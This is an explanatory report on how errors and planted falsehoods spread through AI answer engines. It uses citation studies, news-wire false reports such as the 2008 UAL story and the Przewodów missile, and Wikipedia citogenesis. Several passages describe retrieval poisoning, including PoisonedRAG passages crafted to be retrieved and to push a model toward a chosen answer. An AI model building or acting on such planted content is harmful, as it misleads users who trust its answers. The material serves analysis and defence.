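# Source concentration in AI answer engines: how errors and planted falsehoods spread from a few sources

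## How AI answer engines choose sources, and why independence matters

An AI answer engine searches the web and writes a direct answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer from them. A conventional search engine gives the reader a ranked list of pages to compare, whereas an answer engine does most of the selection before the reader sees anything.

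Source concentration is the degree to which the citations, or the claims behind them, come from a small number of sites or original reports. If thousands of answers depend on one page, that page is a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Errors also spread through error cascades, in which outlets or systems repeat one another's mistake without checking where it came from. Poisoning means placing false documents where a retrieval system will find them in order to change its answers. Falsehoods planted this way spread by the same routes as honest mistakes.

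### One question through the engine

ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question before searching the web. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on certain immune cells. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the results come back, a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names an experimental drug the researcher never mentioned. Google calls its version of this step query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, may set off separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

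The most detailed outside study of this process is *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, through its API, the interface that software uses to query the model. The API returned the model's searches and the pages it retrieved along with each answer. The model wrote about four queries per search, and in 28% of them it added a brand the user had not named. It also rewrote each question differently every time, so two runs on the same day had only 2.7% of their queries in common.

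Each query runs against an index, a store of pages that a crawler has already collected, so a page outside the index cannot be chosen. Google's AI features, for example, can show a page only if it is in Google's Search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet. A typical RAG system splits documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together. The system then ranks candidates by their closeness to the query, among other signals. In the home-internet data, rank correlated more with similarity of meaning than with shared words, but even the correlation with meaning was weak (0.20). Most of the ordering came from signals that Chen and Koudas could not observe.

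ChatGPT was much more likely to cite pages it ranked highly. It retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this advantage is unrelated to quality. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in eight different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and 43% if it came last. Google's Gemini showed no such effect.

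The engine places the chosen material in the model's context, the text the model processes before it writes. Google described this step to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as grounding, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). Search results enter the context alongside other inputs, and the model then generates new text based on a statistical estimate of what a satisfactory response looks like. The model may therefore repeat a false sentence from a retrieved page in full, hedge it, or leave it out.

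Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that the links displayed with an answer are attribution, produced together with the answer and shaped partly by its content. (AEO and GEO, short for answer engine optimization and generative engine optimization, are the trade of getting web content into AI answers; the authors' company sells measurements of it.) Readers can easily mistake these links for a list of what the answer is based on. In the team's captures from ChatGPT's consumer interface, only 5 of 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results that the interface exposed. That seems to contradict Chen and Koudas, who found that all 22,315 pages ChatGPT cited had come from its own searches. The two teams were probably working from different lists. The API returned the pooled results of the model's searches, while the consumer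 interface probably exposed the results of just one. Google has written that its models identify more supporting pages while a response is being generated.

### Four places where dependence can hide

Even if the CCR8 answer links to five different websites, those sites can depend on one another in ways the reader cannot see.

Different answer engines may share a search index. When Microsoft's Bing went down on 23 May 2024, the services that drew on it failed too, as SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024) reported. Search Engine Land's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage* adds the search engine Ecosia to the list. Unlike an outage, a false page that ranks well in a shared index produces no error message in any of the products that use it.

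Outsiders must partly guess which index each answer engine depends on. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found that ten results cited by Anthropic's Claude exactly matched those of Brave Search, which Anthropic had just added to its list of subprocessors. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may send searches from its Enterprise and Edu workspaces to Bing. Peec AI, a company that sells tracking of brands in AI answers, reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT draws on OpenAI's own index plus at least eight outside providers. At least two of the listed providers obtain their results by scraping Google, so the sources are less varied than the number of providers suggests. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to the CMA. However, Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the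 same queries, which is hard to reconcile with heavy use of scraped Google results. The API and the consumer app may have different suppliers, which could explain the discrepancy.

Two engines can also show different pages and still rely on the same websites. Half of those retrieved pages came from sites that did appear in Google's top 50. Pages on one site share an owner, an editorial policy and a login system, and on many popular sites anyone can post. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten platforms in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* and found that some relied heavily on a few domains.

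A page can have more influence on an answer than its single link suggests. The engine splits a question into several searches, and the same page can turn up in more than one of them. Chen and Koudas found that pages returned by several search calls had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. Repeated retrieval may be a fair sign that a page is relevant, but it adds no evidence that the page's claims are true, since each search is returning the same page.

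The hardest kind of dependence to see is a common origin, the first report or document from which others copied a claim. Two people who watched a traffic accident are independent witnesses, but if only one saw it and told the other, there is one witness. On the web, a press release or wire story can reappear on ten sites under ten bylines, and counting links or domains won't show that the ten pages share an origin.

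All of these dependences get worse when little has been published on a topic. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes search terms for which relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic, so that a few pages can dominate the results. Its example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages and did some basic search optimization could have reached the first page.

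Some voids open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa". Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut it off before the attribution. Golebiewski and boyd point out that deleting bad pages does not fix a void, because new ones can take their place as long as nothing better exists.

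Their paper concerns search engines, where a reader can at least see how thin the results are. An answer engine that rewrites queries can take a user from a well-covered subject into a void without the user noticing. For example, there is a sizeable literature on CCR8 drugs in general, but presumably very little on one drug at one year's conferences.

### What five citations are worth

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Take five sources reporting on a yes-or-no matter, each wrong 10% of the time, and an engine that repeats whatever the majority reports. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one source makes a mistake by another no more likely, then the majority is wrong only when at least three sources err on the same question:

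10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.86% of the time. If all five copy one outside report that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and four of the five citations add nothing. If all five copy the report on half of the questions and check for themselves on the other half, the majority is wrong about 5.4% of the time, the average of the two figures.

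Readers usually see five links that all agree, and they can't tell from the screen whether the sources are independent or copies. Unanimous agreement is wrong about once in 59,000 times if the five sources are independent, but once in ten if they are copies.

Statisticians summarize this kind of overlap with an effective number of sources. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. Averaging n equally reliable sources reduces the variance of the error by a factor of n if they are independent, but only by a factor of

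n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

if they are correlated. That quantity is the number of independent sources that would do the same job. When all five sources copy together on half of the questions, r is exactly 0.5, and the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. Twenty of them are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, which here is two.

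| How the five sources work | r | Effective number | Majority wrong | Wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All check for themselves | 0 | 5 | 0.86% | 0.002% |
| Each one separately copies half the time | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| All copy together on half of the questions | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| All copy every time | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The row for separate copying has a higher effective number than the row below it, yet its majority is wrong slightly more often. The formula describes the variance of an average, but the chance of a wrong majority also depends on the pattern of copying, so the formula is only a rough guide to that chance.

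The other assumptions are also generous. Real sources differ in accuracy, and engines do not choose answers by counting votes. The ranking data show that position alone can decide what gets cited. When a question has more than two possible answers, as many do, independent sources seldom give the same wrong one, so real agreement is stronger evidence than the table suggests and copied agreement is more deceptive. The 10% error rate covers honest mistakes across many questions, but someone who plants a falsehood chooses the question, and the copied report is certain to be wrong on it.

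### False text in the index and false text in the model

A false claim can also reach an answer without any search. Language models absorb patterns from their training text and store them in their parameters, the numerical weights that determine their output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish this from retrieval in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which covers content that the system fetches from outside and excludes purely parametric memory.

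A planted page can change answers soon after it enters the index, and it stops doing so once it leaves the index, provided no copies remain. Removing the page doesn't remove a falsehood the model learned in training, which can persist until the developer changes the model. One way to test whether a falsehood comes from search or training is to turn search off and ask again.

Reading the citations is a poorer test. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT mentioned a brand the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named it either. They attribute such mentions to the model's memory, and their tests without search support that reading. But ChatGPT also retrieved about 23 pages per question that it did not cite, and some of those may have supplied the name. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) leaves open whether an uncited mention comes from training, third-party pages or something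 else.

What a model learned in training also affects what it searches for. When ChatGPT's model associated a brand with a question, it included a brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. A false association from training could therefore lead an engine to pages that support it, though none of these studies tested that.

### Retrieved, then adopted

For a false page to do harm through search, the engine has to retrieve it, and the answer then has to adopt its claim. The chance of both is a product:

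P(retrieved and adopted) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieval)

If an engine retrieves a page for 80% of relevant questions and adopts its false claim in 15% of those cases, the page misleads 12% of users. Retrieving the page for 20% of questions and adopting the claim in 60% of those cases would mislead the same share. The remedies would differ, because the first engine retrieves the page too often and the second adopts its claim too readily. The total risk also includes answers that take the claim from memory or from another page. Newly invented claims are useful in experiments because the engine can't have them in memory.

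An attacker's document must also be retrieved and then adopted by the model. PoisonedRAG, an attack covered by Xu and colleagues, uses passages built both to match the target question and to push the model towards a chosen answer. Laboratory tests often skip retrieval and measure only adoption, because the experimenter puts the false document into the model's context by hand. Mehri and colleagues note that results obtained this way do not by themselves transfer to a live engine.

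Researchers studying live engines can usually see only the finished answer. The citation rate, the share of answers that cite a page, is the easiest to measure, but an answer may cite a false page in order to reject it. The adoption rate, the share of answers whose text repeats the page's false claim, is a better measure of harm. Both need repeated trials because answers vary. When Mehri and colleagues sent Google identical requests on the same day, about a third of the pages cited in one AI Overview were missing from the next. Even if a page is missing from three answers in a row, the engine could still show it up to 63% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

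## Three false news reports that spread through news wires and terminals

A news agency such as the Associated Press (AP) or Reuters writes a story once and sends it to thousands of newspapers, broadcasters and websites, many of which publish it unchanged. Financial terminals carry headlines to traders in much the same way. Mistakes travel through these channels as fast as accurate news. The three cases below did not involve AI answer engines, but journalists, economists and the companies involved have reconstructed them almost minute by minute, so readers can see where each chain failed. The first case began with a web crawler.

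### An old bankruptcy with a new date

On 10 December 2002 the Chicago Tribune published a story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company, UAL. The story went into a database shared by the Tribune's sister papers, and for years anyone could find it on the website of one of them, the South Florida Sun-Sentinel.

At 1:00:34 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September 2008, someone opened the 2002 United Airlines article on the Sun-Sentinel's website. The business section had so little traffic at that hour that this one visit apparently put a link to the article in a "most viewed" box, according to Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008). *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), a post on the Google News blog, gives the next events from Google's crawler log. The crawler fetched the business page at 1:17:35 and found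 no United story. It fetched the page again at 1:36:38, found the new link, and followed it 19 seconds later. The article had no dateline, and the only date near it was the one at the top of the web page, 7 September 2008. Google News indexed it as a new story, and the first reader arrived from there three minutes later.

The two companies blamed each other. Tribune at first suggested that Google had highlighted the old story and so created the traffic that made it "popular", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). That was wrong, because both companies' records show that the link was in the box before Google sent anyone to the article. Tribune complained more convincingly that the crawler had already fetched the same story at the same address on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated it as old. Cohen did not explain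 why those earlier visits made no difference.

The story did no harm for about 33 hours. On Monday morning, a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida firm whose newsletter covers the bonds of troubled companies, found it through a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times that the reporter thought the story was new because of its date and because the page also had an item on Hurricane Ike. At 10:53 the reporter posted a one-line summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which carry material from outside firms alongside Bloomberg's own news.

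*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, has the best record of the next two hours. Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) gives somewhat different times.

| Eastern time, 8 September | Carvalho and colleagues | Columbia Journalism Review |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | Newsletter sends its summary to Bloomberg; stock at $11.85 | Newsletter's headline goes out on the terminals |
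| 10:57 | Steep fall begins | |
| 10:59 | | Bloomberg News reports the fall, without a cause |
| 11:00 | Stock reaches its low of $3.00 | |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the old article appears on the terminals | |
| 11:06 | | Bloomberg News reports that UAL has not filed |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading, with the stock near $8 | Bloomberg News sends a wrong headline, seconds after the halt |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
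| 11:29 | Bloomberg says the story dates from 2002 | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes near $11.25 | |

The stock had closed at $12.30 on Friday, so it fell 76% to its low. It ended Monday at $10.92, down 11.2%. On either timing, the price seems to have hit bottom before Bloomberg's newsroom repeated the claim, so the newsletter's single line was the likely cause of the fall. Accounts disagree on whether the first denial came at 11:06 or 11:16. A denial at 11:06 could explain part of the rebound before the halt. If it came at 11:16, the stock had already climbed from $3 to $8 without one, presumably because some traders had opened the link or thought the price absurd.

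At each step, there was some reason to trust the previous one. Google's software treated the date on the Sun-Sentinel's page as the article's date. The newsletter's reporter relied on that date and on the current material around the article. Traders saw a headline on a terminal that cost $20,000 a year. Bloomberg labels outside items as such, but Columbia Journalism Review points out that the company also decides who may post them, so a trader could reasonably assume that somebody had checked them.

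The easiest way to check the story was to open the article. It gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the stock was trading at around $12, and the readers' comments below it dated from 2002. Tribune Company complained in *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002* (2008) that nobody who passed the story on seemed to have read it. An answer engine might do better, since it at least gives a model the page's text, but it's unclear whether the model would detect the wrong share price.

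United saw the headline and told Bloomberg that it was false. The denial reached the same traders over the same terminals within 25 minutes of the original item. Google removed the story from its news index as soon as somebody notified it. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so anyone who had sold at $3 bore the loss.

### How long a corrected falsehood lasts

By Monday afternoon every investor could know that nothing had happened to United. Carvalho and colleagues wanted to measure how long the false story went on affecting the price anyway, and for that they needed a counterfactual, an estimate of what the price would have been without it. They used a simple equation for the stock's return over each 15 minutes:

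United − safe = c + a × (market − safe) + b × (airlines − safe) + d × (oil − safe) + e

Here "safe" is the return on a riskless loan, "market" is the S&P 500 share index, "airlines" is a world index of airline stocks and "oil" is the price of crude. The numbers a, b and d measure how strongly United's stock usually moves with the market, airlines and oil, and c is a constant. The remainder, e, includes the effect of any news about United alone.

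The economists fitted the equation to 3,394 intervals between 3 March and 5 September 2008. It accounted for about 40% of the variation in United's returns. Then they entered the actual movements of the market, the airline index and oil from 8 September, set e to zero, and added the predicted returns to Friday's closing price. The result is the path the stock would have followed if nothing specific to United had happened. They drew error bands around this path, which widen with the square root of elapsed time because small errors accumulate.

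United's stock price stayed more than two standard errors below its predicted path through Wednesday 10 September, the third trading session. It came within one standard error in the sixth session and reached the predicted level in the seventh, on 16 September. The gap averaged 19% from Tuesday to Friday of the first week and was 25% at its widest.

Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, though the story was not about them. At their worst points on the Monday they were down between 25.6% and 31.8%, and they closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. Together with the airline in the story, they had lost about $3.5 billion in market value at the low. The economists built the same kind of counterfactual for these four airlines and found that their prices also recovered slowly.

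The authors tested several explanations for why it took a week, and none of them worked. If the shock had frightened off traders and made the stock hard to sell, the gap between buying and selling prices should have stayed wide, but it was close to normal from the next day. If investors had come to distrust news about United in general, prices should in theory have been unusually volatile, but they were not. The episode also fell in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and United had recently raised cash through a deal with JP Morgan Chase, a bank closely tied to Lehman. But adding a measure of the health of US banks to the equation barely changed the result.

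The method's weakness is that it attributes to the false story anything that moved United's stock without moving the market, the airline index or oil. However, its predictions stayed within 0.3% of the actual price on average from 16 to 24 September, so the equation was not simply drifting. The other four airlines also recovered slowly, which makes unrelated news about United an unlikely explanation, but a shock to large US carriers that hardly affected a world index would look much the same. A week is therefore a decent estimate, but it comes from only one case. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) suggests that normal delays may be longer, because true and false information usually arrive mixed together.

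A share price doesn't measure what people believe, but these investors had money at stake and a correction on their screens. Someone who read a false answer about United in passing would have had much less reason to go back and check.

### One official and two missiles

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile exploded in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to respond to an attack on any one of them, so it mattered a great deal who had fired it.

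At 1:32 p.m. Eastern time, an AP reporter told colleagues on Slack that a senior US intelligence official said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. AP published the claim at 1:41. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* describes what happened in between. The reporter said the source was "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. An editor asked whether to send an alert or wait for a second source. The reporter replied that the decision was above his pay grade, and that he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew. A second editor then published the claim, believing that Nixon had approved the source for this story. Nixon had approved the same source in the past but didn't know about this tip.

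AP had rules against this. In AP's own report, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, Bauder (2022) explains that a news manager must know who an anonymous source is and approve the source's use in the story. A second source must normally confirm the information, unless it comes from an authoritative person in a position to know and is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. One sentence about missiles hardly met that standard. The reporter left the decision to the editors, who relied on an approval that Nixon had given for something else. AP later fired the reporter.

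Accounts differ on how many sources AP had. Responsible Statecraft (2022) calls the first report a one-source story and puts it at 2 p.m., about 20 minutes later than Semafor does. A fuller version that AP sent out the same day, Associated Press' *AP source* (2022), cites "a second person" who confirmed that apparently Russian missiles had struck Poland. Ukraine also fires Russian-made missiles, so that person may have correctly identified the missiles as Russian-made without telling AP who launched them.

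There were reasons to doubt the report at the time. Responsible Statecraft reports that pictures of the debris were already circulating, and that some analysts thought it looked like an S-300, a Soviet-era air-defense missile that Ukraine uses. A Pentagon spokesman said that day that he could neither corroborate nor refute the report, according to Government Executive's *Deadly ‘Projectile’ in Poland Raises Tensions As Russian Strikes Pound Ukraine* (2022).

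AP's alert went to thousands of news outlets, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Reuters passed it on with more care than most. Its story, *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two* (Grant and Pitas, 2022), credited AP and said that Reuters could not immediately confirm the information. But the Washington Free Beacon, a news site, ran the Reuters text under the headline "Report: Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two", so people who read only the headline would have missed Reuters' caveat. The statement that AP had reported a Russian strike also remained true after AP retracted the report, so Reuters could be accurate and still leave its readers misinformed.

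A few minutes after the alert, Fox News cited its own "senior U.S. official" as the source for its report of a Russian missile. This might have been independent confirmation, or the same official might have spoken to both newsrooms. Because the sourcing was anonymous, outsiders couldn't tell how many sources there were.

AP caught the error through its own reporting. Later that day, three other US officials told the agency that Ukrainian forces had probably fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. AP acknowledged that this contradicted the earlier official in its updated story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) carried. Shortly after midnight, more than ten hours after the alert, AP sent newsrooms an advisory about the contradiction. It replaced the original story online with a correction on Wednesday afternoon. By then President Biden had called a Russian attack unlikely, and NATO's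 secretary general had said that the missile was most likely Ukrainian.

### A tariff pause that Reuters got from CNBC

On Monday 7 April 2025, after days of falling share prices, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. Less than two hours later, X users were sharing an all-capitals headline that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

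The timings below come from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025), and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which draws on a longer Wall Street Journal account.

| Eastern time, 7 April | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | Start of the ten minutes in which US stocks gained $2.4 trillion | Wealth Professional |
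| 10:09 | Market begins to climb | Czopek |
| 10:11 | First known post, by a small X account called Hammer Capital | CNN |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with over 800,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it | CNN |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:15 | CNBC anchors read the headline on air | CNN |
| 10:16 or 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner | CNN; Wealth Professional |
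| 10:19 or 10:20 | Reuters sends it out, citing CNBC | CNN; Wealth Professional |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports the White House's denial | Czopek |
| 10:41 | Stocks have lost $2.5 trillion again | Wealth Professional |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters withdraws its alert | CNN |

The market was moving before the first known post. One possible explanation is that the rumor began in private messages. Hammer Capital later said that trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09. But the person behind the account also told NBC News that the post was a reaction to headlines on CNBC and Reuters, and did not reply when asked for evidence that either had carried the claim before 10:11. A supposed Goldman Sachs note containing the headline also circulated, but the bank said it had found no sign that the note was authentic. Another possible explanation is that stocks were already recovering from their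 early lows, as CNN observed, and the false headline turned a modest rise into a sharp one. Nobody has established which is right. Either way, some of the $2.4 trillion came before any public post, so posts on X cannot account for the whole sum.

People then took the rise in prices as evidence for the rumor. The person behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they had found nothing on the main newswires but judged the headline reliable because the market was up about 4.5%. CNBC's anchors were looking for the cause of the rally, and the headline seemed to explain it. One of them said on air that the network would try to find out where it came from. Meanwhile, an employee wrongly believed that the report had been confirmed and put it in the banner. Viewers who then bought shares because of the banner would have pushed prices up further, making the headline seem more credible.

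Reuters took the headline from CNBC. California Insider reports that Reuters mentioned CNBC only in the second version of its alert, while CNN describes the alert as citing the network. Each company later described the error as coming from elsewhere. Reuters said it had drawn on a CNBC headline, and CNBC said on air that the White House had dismissed "a wire headline", according to Mediaite's *CNBC And Reuters Fuel Market Chaos With Inaccurate Reporting*. The X accounts Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg both said at some point that they had got the news from Reuters, although Reuters published it at least six minutes after they did.

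By 10:20 a reader could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters, but the effective number of sources was at most one. The best check that morning came from ForexLive, a much smaller outlet than the others. Before CNBC aired the story, ForexLive noticed that nobody could say where the headline came from.

The White House caught the error, though at first it seemed as confused as everyone else, according to the Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). CNBC reported the White House's denial within about 20 minutes of its own mistake. Reuters updated its stories but did not formally withdraw its alert until almost two hours after the denial.

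Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. The earlier report was still false, because Hassett had not said what it attributed to him. But anyone checking it a week later would have found many accurate articles about a 90-day pause that excluded China, and software that matches claims by their wording could easily count those articles as confirmation.

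### How an agency takes a story back

A news agency cannot edit its clients' websites, so when it makes an error, it sends another message over the same wire and relies on each client to act on it.

AP and Reuters used several kinds of message in these cases. AP first sent rewritten versions of the Poland story as new facts came in, then sent newsrooms an advisory to tell editors that the new assessment contradicted what they already had. Its formal correction, Associated Press' *Correction* (2022), was written for publication and gave the false claim, its anonymous source and what later reporting had found in two sentences. Reuters withdrew the tariff story altogether. In its notice, reproduced in TheWrap's *Reuters Retracts Bogus Report That Trump Was Considering Tariffs Pause* (2025), Reuters explained where the error came from and added, "There will be no substitute," so clients knew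 not to wait for a corrected version. Reuters also changed the headline at the story's existing link so that anyone who followed it would find the withdrawal.

The AP's clients handled the correction differently. ABC 17 News, a television station in Missouri, ran it as a separate item under the headline "Correction: Russia-Ukraine-War story", which mentions neither Poland nor a missile. WTKR, a station in Virginia, put the note at the top of a rewritten article, Associated Press' *Missile hit Polish village near Ukraine border, 2 killed* (2022). This was more useful to readers, although the new article misidentified NATO's Jens Stoltenberg as the secretary-general of the UN. Stored copies of the Free Beacon's page and of the AP story on the University of North Florida student newspaper's site carry no correction.

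Answer engines have no obvious equivalent to this system. An agency knows who its clients are and can send them all a notice about a particular story. An engine can drop a bad page when it next fetches the page or when somebody complains, much as Google News did with the United story. That helps people who ask later, but it doesn't notify those who already received an answer. Even deleting the page may not be enough, because in an experiment described later in this report, citations persisted after the pages were gone.

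Uncorrected copies can also mislead an answer engine. Suppose somebody asks who fired the missile that hit Przewodów, and the engine retrieves three pages: AP's correction, the student newspaper's copy of the original story and the Free Beacon's copy of Reuters. The two copies attribute the missile to Russia, and both depend on the AP report that the correction retracts. An engine that counted pages would therefore give the wrong answer. To avoid this, it would have to recognize that the correction also applies to the other two pages, as an editor at a client newsroom is supposed to do.

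AP's clients received a notice, though they could ignore it. But to reach people who already have a wrong answer from an answer engine, its operator would need a record of which pages went into which answers. An operator that also keeps users' past conversations could then mark the affected answer the next time the user opened it.

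## Circular citation on Wikipedia and in AI-written reference pages

In the three news cases, each error spread from one origin, which a reader could in principle have found by following the credits back. In circular citation, the credits lead back to the page where the reader started, because that page cites a source that took the claim from it, directly or indirectly. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of such incidents and call the process citogenesis, a word the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined in 2011.

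### An eleventh name for a minister

Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a German baron with ten given names, was officially appointed economics minister on 9 February 2009. The evening before, somebody added an eleventh name, Wilhelm, to his Wikipedia entry. Dozens of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters repeated it within hours. The anonymous editor later called the edit an experiment to see how a small change spreads and who notices it, according to The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power*.

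On Monday the mass-circulation daily Bild printed all eleven names on its front page and asked whether readers had to remember them. Spiegel Online, Germany's leading news site, made the same mistake, although the news agency DPA had sent it the correct name. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that Spiegel Online later admitted its writer had checked the name only against Wikipedia.

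A Wikipedia editor noticed the extra name and deleted it. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* recounts that somebody then restored it, citing one of the press stories as proof. The prankster confessed on a media-criticism site on the Tuesday, Bild and Spiegel Online published corrections, and the Wikipedia entry went back to ten names.

The loop runs like this:

1. Somebody adds a claim to Wikipedia without a source.
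2. A reporter copies the claim and doesn't mention where it came from.
3. An editor sees that the claim has no source and deletes it.
4. Another editor finds the reporter's story and restores the claim, with the story as its source.
5. The next reporter finds a claim with a respectable citation and repeats it.

Step 3 can be missing. *The lore of Kalloor*, an article by Svampesky in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that an anonymous editor added a supposed Chinese name for the kiwifruit, meaning "hairy bush fruit", to Wikipedia. The Guardian used the name, and the Wikipedia article then cited The Guardian.

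Most citation checks test whether the cited page exists and contains the claim. The story about Guttenberg passed both tests. It also came from a professional news organization, and Wikipedia's rules favor claims that readers can verify in such a source.

Checking dates breaks the loop. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article with its date and time, so an editor can find when a claim first appeared and then look for an older source. No source from before 8 February 2009 could have listed Wilhelm among the minister's names, because the prankster had not yet made it up.

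A source's date has to be compared with the date the claim first appeared on Wikipedia. The press story was older than the edit that restored Wilhelm, so an editor who checked only that edit would have accepted the story as a source. Something similar happened with "fluffle", supposedly a northern Canadian word for a group of rabbits. An editor added it in 2007, it disappeared in 2010, and it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011.

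### Six years of the "Brazilian aardvark"

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say the animal was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. He told Eric Randall of The New Yorker he had added the name "sort of as a joke". The blog post *Proof that Wikipedia still needs to be taken with a grain of salt* (2014) reproduces the start of Randall's article.

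The nickname stayed for about six years. The Independent, the Daily Express, Metro and The Daily Telegraph used it, as did a book from the University of Chicago and one from Cambridge. All four newspapers printed it on 21 June 2010, in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain, so they probably took it from one another or from a shared press release. The Cambridge book may have used the name knowingly, since a reader of Svampesky's article pointed out that it appears there in a passage on copying other people's errors. The six citations may therefore include only two independent cases of someone trusting Wikipedia.

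Wikipedia's editors removed the nickname after The New Yorker published its article in May 2014, according to the Wikipedia entry *Brazilian aardvark*. In this case and Guttenberg's, the prankster explained the joke in public. Someone who plants a claim for profit has no reason to reveal it, so such claims may well last longer.

Applying the date test to four claims gives these results:

| Claim | First on Wikipedia | Outside source | Is the source older? |
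|---|---|---|---|
| Guttenberg is also called Wilhelm | 8 February 2009 | Press reports from the following hours | No |
| The coati is also a "Brazilian aardvark" | July 2008 | Four newspapers, June 2010 | No |
| A group of rabbits is a "fluffle" | 2007 | A source from 2011 | No |
| The apostle Thomas died at Kalloor, India | 31 August 2005 | A conference in early August 2005 | Yes |

Svampesky concludes that the name Kalloor did not originate on Wikipedia, because the record of a conference on early Christianity in India mentions it. Editors still deleted the article in 2024 because one passing mention was not enough to support it. An older source can show that a claim did not start on Wikipedia, but the source itself can still be wrong.

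Failing the test doesn't prove a claim false either. An editor may add something true without a source, and a reporter may later confirm it independently. Nicknames are especially hard to judge, because an invented one becomes real if enough people use it. In 2006 an editor made up a name for the Pringles mascot on Wikipedia, and Pringles later adopted it.

A circular claim may persist despite good evidence against it. In 2009 somebody gave the wrong release year, 1991, for a Casio watch on Wikipedia, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but because the BBC counted as a reliable source, the wrong year stayed until a television station reported on the mix-up in 2019.

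### An encyclopedia that seldom credits Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles without human editors. Readers can suggest edits, but Grok decides which changes to make.

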